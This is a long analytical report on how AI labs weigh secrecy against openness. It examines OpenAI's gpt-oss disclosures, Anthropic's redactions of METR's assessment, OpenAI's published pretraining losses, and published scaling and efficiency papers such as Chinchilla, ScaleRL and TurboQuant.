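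In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that companies were most opaque about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI scored 14. IBM has less to lose by explaining its methods because it doesn't compete to build the most capable model. But competition can't explain all of the variation, because the other frontier labs in the index scored near the middle, far above xAI.

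### What OpenAI kept back when it released gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss release is a cleaner comparison than the table because one company chose what to disclose and what to withhold about the same model at the same time. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the larger one as having 36 layers, each with 128 experts, four of which process each token. OpenAI also published the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, and the format for messages between the model, users and tools.

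OpenAI had to reveal the architecture once it decided to release the weights, because nobody can run a model without knowing how its weights fit together. Most of the design was already public. OpenAI credits earlier papers for nearly every component and describes the models as building on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Rivals learned which known components OpenAI had combined in a model that roughly matched its small o4-mini and mostly trailed its stronger o3. They didn't learn the architecture of its best models, which OpenAI might still guard closely.

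The weights reveal much less about how OpenAI produced them, and the card is vague on this. OpenAI describes the pretraining data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It gives more detail about what it removed, saying that it reused filters from GPT-4o to take out hazardous material, especially on biological weapons. It doesn't name the optimiser or give a learning rate. It explains the reinforcement learning mainly by comparing it to o3's unpublished method, and describes the training problems as "a wide range of problems from coding, math, science, and more".

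Copyright lawsuits may explain why OpenAI hid its data sources, but neither lawsuits nor lack of time can explain why it left out the learning rate. The safety concerns that OpenAI raised in 2023 are harder to dismiss. A good training recipe could help someone build a dangerous model, and OpenAI can't take it back once it's published. But the same is true of the weights it released, and OpenAI acknowledges that attackers could retrain them to remove the safeguards. Before the release, it tested this risk by trying to make the larger model dangerous, using what it calls its "field-leading training stack". It concluded that even then the model didn't reach its threshold for high biological, chemical or cyber risk. A lab could reasonably judge a weak model safe to release and the method behind a stronger one too dangerous to publish. That argument applies to the reinforcement learning, which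 resembled o3's, but hardly to the number of training tokens.

Competition explains the omissions more simply. The weights let a rival use a model that OpenAI has already surpassed, while the training recipe could help the rival build its own next model. OpenAI seems to have been willing to give away the model but not the method for making a better one. It withheld the data mix, the optimiser settings and the reinforcement learning details together, so the release doesn't show which of them OpenAI valued most.

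OpenAI's silence about reinforcement learning is more informative because DeepSeek had already published its own method. DeepSeek's paper on R1, which came out seven months before gpt-oss, described its algorithm, its reward rules and some approaches that had failed. If OpenAI's method had been much the same, rivals would have gained little from reading about it. The silence therefore suggests that OpenAI believed its method was still better than the public one. It may instead have thought that a similar method wasn't worth writing up, but this is less likely, because it was already writing a detailed card and a few more paragraphs would have taken little work.

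## How much do labs appear to think their capability secrets are worth?

OpenAI's gpt-oss release shows which secrets the company preferred to keep, but not how much it would give up to keep them. Two decisions from November 2026, about what to publish on how fast each lab's models were improving, come closer to showing that, because each lab had to weigh competition against openness and explain its choice publicly. Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence, while OpenAI published some of its own.

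### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR summary quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

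Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose when its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

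| What METR saw | What the public got | Likely use to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | An estimate that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before | Shows where Anthropic stands |
| Interviews and staff polls | Selected comments and averages | Shows roughly how much AI helps researchers |
| Intermediate measures | Withheld | Could show which parts of training are improving |
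| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Withheld | Could show how much Anthropic gains from better methods rather than more chips |
| Bottlenecks | Details withheld | Could show which obstacles to tackle first |
| Forecasts for a future model | Details withheld | Could show what a rival will have to beat |

Anthropic let METR publish results but removed much of what might explain them. Rivals can learn something about Anthropic's results by testing its products, but those tests don't reveal which research directions paid off.

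Anthropic lost some credibility by removing the evidence. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. One journalist called for Congress to subpoena the company. Anthropic also gave up feedback from outside scientists, who might have helped interpret the evidence. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.

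A desire to hide something alarming is a poor explanation for most of the redactions, because Anthropic let METR publish the alarming conclusion and later said that it broadly agreed. Forecasts may be an exception, since a company preparing to go public has legal reasons to be careful about predictions.

Competition doesn't explain everything Anthropic held back either. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Knowing that number would not help a rival train a better model, and Anthropic let METR publish it three months later. But the difference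 mattered to people judging the risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models. Apart from a few exceptions that METR noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That exercise examined whether AI agents inside the companies might misbehave, while the later one examined how Anthropic was getting faster. This suggests that Anthropic redacts most heavily where the information is commercially valuable, though METR also investigated in more depth the second time.

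Anthropic put secrecy ahead of its credibility when it explained why its Mythos Preview model was so much better than earlier ones. It attributed the gains to human research rather than help from AI, and it had a strong interest in being believed, since the alternative was that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's admission that its most direct evidence was also what it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were "research-sensitive". Anthropic shared more detail only with external reviewers.

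In late November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, calling the missing information "highly commercially sensitive". White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety.

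Anthropic's response to the request for a confidential copy is better evidence of how much it values its secrets than its response to the request for publication. Suppose the details would cost Anthropic $1 billion if they reached its rivals, and that sharing them with the committee carried a 1 per cent risk of a leak. The expected loss would be $10 million, which Anthropic might accept to keep the goodwill of a government it works with. If it refuses anyway, it must think that the secrets are worth more, that a leak is more likely, or that the report contains something else it doesn't want the committee to read.

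### The losses that OpenAI published

Seventeen days after METR's assessment, OpenAI disclosed a measure of its progress that it had kept mostly private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use pretraining loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. As a first step, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models it had trained since GPT-3.5.

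A base model predicts text one token at a time by giving each possible next token a probability. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and grows as the probability falls. The average loss over a test set is called the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity.

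Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 50 per cent, then 25 per cent, then 50 per cent. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69, which average 0.92. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives the perplexity, about 2.5. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The log-perplexities below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other columns are calculated from them, assuming natural logarithms. The typical probability is a geometric mean.

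| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

The differences look small, but they compound over the thousands of tokens in a long program or proof.

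*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses even though they were released almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 must therefore have come from post-training and reasoning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

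The measure has other weaknesses. A model that splits text into different tokens can get a different score without being better or worse, and OpenAI changed its tokeniser during the period. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that the decision to publish "took some consideration" because it gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. OpenAI was openly weighing two terms of the inequality from earlier in this report, the gain to rivals and the benefit to safety.

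The gain to rivals was probably modest. OpenAI disclosed results but not methods, so nobody can copy the improvement from the graph. Competitors can't compare their own models directly, because they don't have OpenAI's private code to test them on. They do learn that pretraining has started to yield gains again, which could persuade them to spend more on it. In Ben Cottier's account, other labs learned a similar lesson from GPT-3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the record as rare evidence from a closed lab that pretraining was still improving.

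The record may also help outsiders work out how OpenAI's products are related, since two products with nearly the same loss may share a base model. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that OpenAI builds several models from the same base and doesn't disclose which models share one.

OpenAI may also have benefited in ways unrelated to safety. The graph was good news for the company, and Verrecchia's model predicts that managers will disclose good news once it is good enough to justify the cost. OpenAI published no comparable record during the years when its losses were almost flat. Proposing the measure also gave it influence over any future limits on training and put pressure on its rivals to disclose as much. Mowshowitz promptly called on Anthropic and Google to do so. Pachocki's stated reason may still have been sincere, but OpenAI might have published even if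 it had put little value on shared safety measures.

### Did the two labs make opposite choices?

Anthropic may have redacted loss figures like those OpenAI published. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate without access to the unredacted report, strongly suspects that it contains them, because they would have been an obvious thing for METR to examine. Mowshowitz quotes this suggestion and also notes that Anthropic prefers to measure progress by testing what models can do.

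If Calvin is right, the two labs made opposite decisions about almost the same information, but that wouldn't prove they disagree about its value to rivals. Anthropic's curve might point to a particular technique that OpenAI's doesn't, or it might be less flattering. OpenAI also got credit for proposing a common measure, while Anthropic had already earned some credit for giving METR access.

However, OpenAI disclosed nothing comparable to most of what Anthropic redacted. OpenAI published a single measure of finished base models, while METR's list of missing evidence includes bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress, which are closer to advice on what to do next. The public got figures for how good both labs' models were, but neither lab explained how it had improved them.

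The two labs also disclosed information under different conditions. OpenAI chose which number to publish. METR asked Anthropic for whatever would best answer its question, so it saw information that no lab would have volunteered, and Anthropic then had to decide what to redact. A lab that opens its records to evaluators can easily look more secretive than one that publishes a graph. A fair comparison would be between Anthropic's redactions and those OpenAI would make after a similar inspection.

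Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets, according to two people familiar with the talks. Weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

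The labs also worried that evaluators working inside one company could carry its secrets to another. Proposals included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at a competitor at the same time. Another person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a lab considers crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

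The private negotiations are better evidence of how much labs value their secrets than the public promises are. A lab that promises evaluators independence improves its reputation immediately and gives up nothing until an evaluator wants to publish something valuable. In the negotiations, the labs risked delaying reviews they had publicly asked for, and looking hypocritical if the details came out, as they did. In the METR assessment, Anthropic reconciled its promise with its secrets by letting METR control its conclusions while limiting how much of the evidence appeared with them.

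### What the labs have paid to protect secrets

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some algorithmic secrets were worth $100 million and consisted of a few lines of code. The figure is plausible. If a small change to the training program cut the cost of a $1 billion run by a tenth, it would save $100 million, and any rival that learned of it could save a similar share of its own training costs.

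But Amodei gave up nothing by saying this, and he had a reason to choose a large number: he was talking about industrial espionage and wanted the US government to help AI companies defend themselves. He didn't identify a secret or explain how he had valued it. His remark shows that Anthropic's chief executive wanted people to think of algorithmic secrets as very valuable. Cases where labs gave something up are better evidence of whether they act on that belief.

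OpenAI gave up some of its customers' goodwill in September 2024, when it released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, although developers using OpenAI's paid service were charged for the hidden tokens too. OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It wanted to leave the reasoning uncensored so that monitoring would work, but didn't want to show users uncensored text. It conceded that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages.

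OpenAI listed the three reasons together, so the decision alone doesn't show how much competition mattered. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which showed its full reasoning to anyone, so rivals had another source of reasoning to train on and less to gain from OpenAI's. Within weeks OpenAI began to show longer summaries of its o3-mini model's reasoning. It still withheld the raw text, and its product chief, Kevin Weil, explained that showing all of it would help competitors distil the model. Monitoring was no easier or harder than before, so the change suggests that competition was an important reason, whether it came from rivals who might copy the reasoning or from a product that showed more of it.

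OpenAI made the full reasoning visible in gpt-oss, where it had little left to protect. But this is weak evidence about its motives, because a company can't hide a model's reasoning from people who run the model on their own computers.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went to court to keep its training data secret. A California law known as AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used, including the sources or owners and whether the material is copyrighted. xAI sued in December 2025, days before the law took effect. It argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak. OpenAI and Anthropic posted brief summaries instead. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had described the value of its datasets only in general terms and hadn't shown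 that it would have to reveal a trade secret.

The lawsuit shows that xAI would rather pay lawyers and attract publicity than comply quietly. Legal fees are small for a company that has raised billions of dollars, so this is weak evidence that xAI values its secrets highly. It may also have been worried about copyright claims. The other two labs complied in a few paragraphs, so they must have thought that a vague summary gave away very little or that a fight wasn't worth the trouble.

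Suing over stolen secrets is risky for a company because it has to identify the secrets to the court, usually under seal, and let the other side's lawyers examine its records. xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, accusing him of taking confidential files before he joined OpenAI, and sued OpenAI itself the next month. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself had acquired or used the secrets improperly, but she allowed xAI to amend it. xAI's willingness to sue is some evidence that it valued the files. But xAI's founder, Elon Musk, was already fighting OpenAI in another case, and a lawsuit can be worth bringing just to distract a competitor or deter other employees from leaving.

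The clearest payments labs make to protect their secrets go to departing staff. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-compete clauses of up to a year and paid them during that time. Suppose a researcher earns £500,000 a year. DeepMind would pay for the full year only if it expected to lose more than £500,000 by letting the researcher join a competitor immediately. If 40 such researchers left in a year, DeepMind would pay them £20 million.

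The delay is worth at least that much to DeepMind, and could be worth many times more. But secrecy isn't the only benefit of the payment, which also keeps a skilled person off a rival's team, and the prospect of an idle year may persuade others to stay. DeepMind's choice of a year also doesn't show how long its secrets remain valuable, because English courts won't enforce a restriction that lasts longer than is reasonable.

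Even on generous assumptions, labs' visible spending on lawyers and idle researchers falls well short of Amodei's $100 million figure for a single secret. His figure could still be right, because a lab can often protect a valuable secret at little expense by not publishing it. But the evidence for such high valuations is mainly the word of people who benefit from them. The labs' largest sacrifices have been of trust rather than money, and nobody has estimated how much trust Anthropic lost when it asked readers to accept METR's conclusions without most of the evidence.

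## Why do labs still publish some scaling studies and efficiency techniques?

DeepMind, Meta and Google have all published scaling studies or efficiency techniques, even though such work can help rivals. A scaling study can save a rival from a badly planned training run, and an efficiency technique can make every answer from a rival's model cheaper to produce. There are several possible explanations for why labs publish this work, and each implies a different pattern in what a lab publishes and when.

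| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The result is out of date inside the lab | The lab publishes long after it first used the result, and has something better by then |
| Rivals already have it | Similar work is already public, or rivals' models show that they know it |
| The lab doesn't use it | The lab tests it on other developers' models and never says that its own products rely on it |
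| The lab gains when everyone's costs fall | It cheapens something the lab buys or gives away, and the lab helps others adopt it |
| The authors insisted on publishing | The authors include academics or people who are leaving |

### DeepMind's Chinchilla study

In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a study of how a language model's loss depends on its size. They advised a developer with ten times as much computing power to make its model 5.5 times bigger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Most of the largest models of the next two years were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, regardless of size.

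Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was wasteful. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best size for a given budget in three ways. All three gave much the same answer, which was that size and data should grow at about the same rate. A tenfold budget should therefore buy a model about 3.2 times bigger, trained on 3.2 times as much text. One of the three methods fitted this formula for the loss, L:

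L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little training.

DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993 for Gopher, where the second term comes from limited model size and the third from limited data, so most of the avoidable loss came from too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about the same computing power to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. On a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60 per cent.

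By the same formula, a model of Gopher's size would need about 750 billion tokens, and twice Chinchilla's computing power, to match Chinchilla's loss. A rival that read the paper before a large training run could have cut the run's cost roughly in half.

The lesson was also easy to apply. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that when the two exponents are about equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays around 20 to 1 and hardly changes with the compute budget. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other researchers have confirmed that model size and data should grow together. Developers now often train small models far beyond this ratio because small models are cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains.

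DeepMind withheld Chinchilla's weights and training text but disclosed its layers, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and data mix, including the 30 per cent that came from books. A year later, OpenAI withheld nearly all of these details for GPT-4. DeepMind's disclosure mainly helped companies rich enough to train very large models, which were its closest competitors.

None of the five explanations fits this case well. Chinchilla was new and better than Gopher, so the result was neither out of date nor unused. Rivals' published models suggested that they hadn't discovered the result. A better explanation is that DeepMind had little to lose, because it wasn't selling a language model in March 2022 and ChatGPT didn't exist yet. In the earlier inequality, the gain to rivals (G) was large, but the share of it that came at DeepMind's expense (λ) was small.

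The study also shows how a lab can benefit from publishing. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the 2020 study had gone wrong partly because it used the same learning-rate schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they should. Unless OpenAI had already found the mistake, publishing its study got it a correction from DeepMind, but only because DeepMind published too.

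### Meta's study of reinforcement learning

Meta's paper came out in October 2025, when competition was much fiercer, and it covers reinforcement learning, which OpenAI has described only vaguely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to predict the outcome of a long training run from its early stages. They used this formula:

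R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves after C GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour. R₀ is the share it solves at the start, and A is the ceiling on that share. M is the number of GPU-hours needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent, its ceiling is 60 per cent and B is 2. It solves 40 per cent after M GPU-hours, 52 per cent after twice as many and about 58 per cent after four times as many, so further training would add little.

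Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They tested each design choice in runs of up to 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to check that each was worth keeping. Finally, they trained a model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted their formula to the first half of that run and it predicted a ceiling of 64.5 per cent. The model levelled off at about 65 per cent. The type of curve that researchers normally fit to pretraining predicted a ceiling of 100 per cent.

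The most useful lesson for a rival is probably how to recognise methods that do well in short runs but have lower performance ceilings, since a developer that relies on short tests may choose one of them. Other changes only help a model reach its ceiling sooner, but more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent in an early test.

Meta disclosed the whole training objective, the learning rate, the batch size and even the phrase that cuts off overlong reasoning, and it used public problem sets for the reinforcement learning. But Khatri and colleagues didn't itemise the worked solutions they used to prepare the model for that stage, and they released code for fitting the curves but not for training.

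University researchers stood to gain most, because few could afford such experiments. Frontier labs probably had less to learn. OpenAI had already increased its computing for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3, which would have been reckless without some way to forecast the results. The components of ScaleRL were also public. Its loss function and more precise arithmetic, for example, came from MiniMax, a Chinese developer. Meta's contribution was to compare the methods at scale and show which worked together.

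The list of authors also suggests that secrecy was less valuable to Meta because people outside the company already had some of the knowledge. Four of the nine did the work at Meta but gave only a university as their affiliation, and academics usually need to publish. A fifth had left for a start-up, Periodic Labs, by the time the paper appeared.

Meta might also have hoped to make its open-weight Llama models more useful by helping outsiders train them. But in that case it had good reason to release the training code as well.

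### Google's TurboQuant

While a model writes an answer, it stores numbers called keys and values for every token so far to avoid recalculating them. This cache grows with the length of the text. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, stores 65,536 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, the cache for a 100,000-token text takes up about 13 gigabytes. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) compressed the cache to 3.5 bits per number without reducing answer quality in its tests. At that size, the cache for the same text would take up less than 3 gigabytes.

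TurboQuant first randomly rotates each list of numbers. The rotated numbers follow a known distribution whatever the original data, so the program can round them using a table prepared in advance. But rounding distorts the model's comparisons between tokens. With one bit per number, its estimates of these comparisons average only 64 per cent of the true value. A version of TurboQuant corrects this by using one bit per number to record the direction of the remaining error. Zandieh and colleagues prove that the method's average squared rounding error is at most about 2.7 times the lowest that any method could guarantee.

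The TurboQuant paper lays out its algorithm step by step, and outsiders could use it. The vLLM project's *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* tests it on four open models using vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. Engineers at AMD, a chipmaker, describe the further work needed to make the algorithm competitive in a real service. Cloud companies and rival labs could do the same work.

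Google said much less about its own use of the method. Zandieh and colleagues tested it on a single chip with Llama and Ministral, small open models from Meta and Mistral. Nearly a year later, Zandieh and Mirrokni's blog post *TurboQuant* (2026) named the cache in "models like Gemini" as a major application but didn't say that Gemini used the method. TechInformed's *Google publishes TurboQuant to ease AI memory strain* notes that Google had published no plan to put it into products.

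One would expect this if Google didn't use TurboQuant, but also if it did and preferred not to tell competitors. Google may also have had a better version. Rivals could already compress the same cache with several other published methods, though TurboQuant did better than those in Google's tests.

Google buys a great deal of memory, so it might also gain if everyone needed less, though nothing shows that it published for this reason. On the day of the blog post, shares in Micron fell by 3 per cent and shares in SanDisk by 5.7 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Google's new compression algorithm cut memory stocks within hours of publication* (2026). Investors apparently expected weaker demand for memory. But lower share prices don't make memory itself cheaper, and people could have more long conversations if those cost less, which would add to demand.

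The full method was public in April 2025, but investors reacted only when Google advertised it eleven months later. Publishing a valuable method doesn't guarantee much attention, and a company can get a lot of attention without publishing any method.

### Results without methods

Magic, an American start-up, took the second course in September 2026. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company's training recipe is more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open-weight base models. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the computing power, for around $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million on a larger run, and the resulting model beat every open base model Magic tested at predicting unseen text.

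Magic explains its measurements carefully. It tested its models on private code, recent research papers and new solutions to mathematics problems, and removed any test document that shared a 96-character passage with its training data. It also discloses the total computing power used for each model.

But Magic reveals almost nothing about how it achieved the improvement. It attributes the gain to "tens of changes" in architecture, optimiser, training objective and data, without naming them. It says developers can delete some standard features of language models without harm, but doesn't identify those either. Rivals do learn how Magic chooses between ideas. It trains three models of very different sizes for each proposed change and keeps the change only if the trend suggests it will help a large model.

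Magic also lists the parameter and training token counts that competitors had published for their models, but leaves its own blank. Outsiders can't work them out from the total compute. The run that matched DeepSeek used 1.58 × 10²³ operations, and dividing by six gives parameters times tokens, or about 2.6 × 10²². That could mean 20 billion active parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 50 billion active parameters and 530 billion tokens. The Chinchilla study showed that how a developer divides compute between the two can make a large difference to a model's performance.

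Part of Magic's advantage may come from specialisation. Magic chose its data to suit coding and AI research and gave low priority to subjects such as local news and sport, while DeepSeek had to serve a wider range of users. Outsiders can't tell how much of the advantage came from data better suited to these tests and how much from methods that would help any model.

An announcement like this can give a lab much of the benefit of publishing, by impressing investors and potential recruits, while rivals learn little except that such an improvement is possible. It is therefore weak evidence that Magic values open research. DeepMind, Meta and Google could have announced their results in the same way, but they also explained their methods.

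OpenAI's graph of its pretraining losses is another result without a method. Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement in OpenAI's models came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs. It isn't clear whether OpenAI or Anthropic published any usable scaling or efficiency method in 2026. Such a paper would be especially informative, because both companies depend heavily on selling access to their models.

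### How long the labs waited

Labs seldom reveal when they first used a technique, so it is hard to test whether they publish only outdated work. The dates below set some limits on when they could have first used each technique.

| Work | Earliest known date inside the lab | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Model dated December 2020 | December 2021 | About 12 months |
| Chinchilla | Model dated March 2022 | March 2022 | Less than a month after the model, longer after the first experiments |
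| ScaleRL | Includes methods that MiniMax published in June 2025 | October 2025 | Probably no more than 4 months |
| TurboQuant | Unknown | April 2025 | Unknown |

Only Gopher had a long delay before publication. In Ben Cottier's history, it overtook GPT-3 within seven months, but DeepMind didn't describe it publicly until a year after that, in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). By then DeepMind probably knew that Gopher was too big for its training data, because the Chinchilla paper appeared only three months later, and DeepMind could hardly have trained more than 400 models and then Chinchilla itself in that time.

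Gopher therefore fits the prediction that labs publish what they have already surpassed. But DeepMind may also have needed much of the year to write the paper, since Rae and colleagues evaluated the models on 152 tasks and studied their biases. Two other companies announced language models of similar or greater size during 2021, which reduced the value of keeping Gopher secret.

By contrast, Meta can't have kept the final ScaleRL result to itself for long if it took the loss function and the arithmetic fix from MiniMax's paper. In that case, it can't have had the finished recipe before June 2025, and the longest run would then have taken about 52 days on the 80 chips that Khatri and colleagues describe. Meta also seems to have had no blanket rule like the six-month embargo reported at Google DeepMind.

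### What the papers reveal about the value of openness

These papers show that labs don't hide everything that could help a rival. But labs probably lost little by publishing them, so publishing them doesn't mean that labs place a high value on open capabilities research.

Meta's paper gives a rough idea of what publishing costs a lab. A rival can't gain much more from a result than the cost of getting it independently, plus the value of the time saved. If a GPU-hour costs $3, Meta's 400,000 GPU-hours cost about $1.2 million. Salaries would add to that, and several rivals might benefit, but many of them had probably done similar experiments already. Meta would have had reason to publish even if it valued the recruits, credit and feedback at only a few million dollars, far less than the $100 million Amodei said some algorithmic secrets are worth.

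Better evidence would be a paper explaining a method the lab was using in its best products, which rivals lacked and could use to take its customers. Chinchilla came closest, but DeepMind had no language model customers to lose. Google had such customers when it published TurboQuant, but there is no public evidence that it relied on the method. Meta's recipe was recent, but anyone could have assembled its components from published work.

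## How much of what is published serves recruiting and reputation?

If publishing harms a lab as little as it seems to have harmed Meta, even a modest benefit would justify it. A lab might publish mainly to attract staff or improve its image. Its papers would then be weak evidence that it values open science for its own sake.

### The 2016 email

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the most direct evidence for the recruiting explanation. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI launched, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind emailed Elon Musk, an OpenAI funder, to argue that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe, and linked to a blog post on the subject. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the exchange from court records.

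Sutskever accepted part of the argument, that openness would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware if AI arrived suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

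OpenAI released the email in March 2024, after Musk sued it. His lawsuit accused OpenAI of becoming a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft in all but name (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI (2024) used the email to show that Musk had never expected it to share everything. In the main text of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment.

The email is good evidence of motive because Sutskever wrote it privately, eight years before OpenAI had any reason to publish it. But he was one founder of a tiny organisation with no product, and he may have changed his mind later.

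His reasoning predicts that OpenAI would share nearly everything while it was building a team and then gradually share less. OpenAI did roughly that between the first GPT in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023. But competition would also explain this sequence, because OpenAI's secrets became commercially valuable over the same years.

GPT-3 is a slightly better test of whether labs publish to recruit. A lab that does should keep crediting its researchers even after it stops releasing its models. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, withholding the weights but publishing a detailed paper with 31 named authors. GPT-4's report still listed its contributors, but gave too little detail about their methods for outsiders to judge their work. By then ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and the company needed papers less to attract applicants.

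### Apple's change of policy

Apple moved from secrecy towards openness. In November 2016 Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, said that Apple's secrecy could make it harder to hire the best people, according to Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*. He told Business Insider that if a company forbids scientists to talk about their work, "you basically ruin their career". Facebook required its AI researchers to publish.

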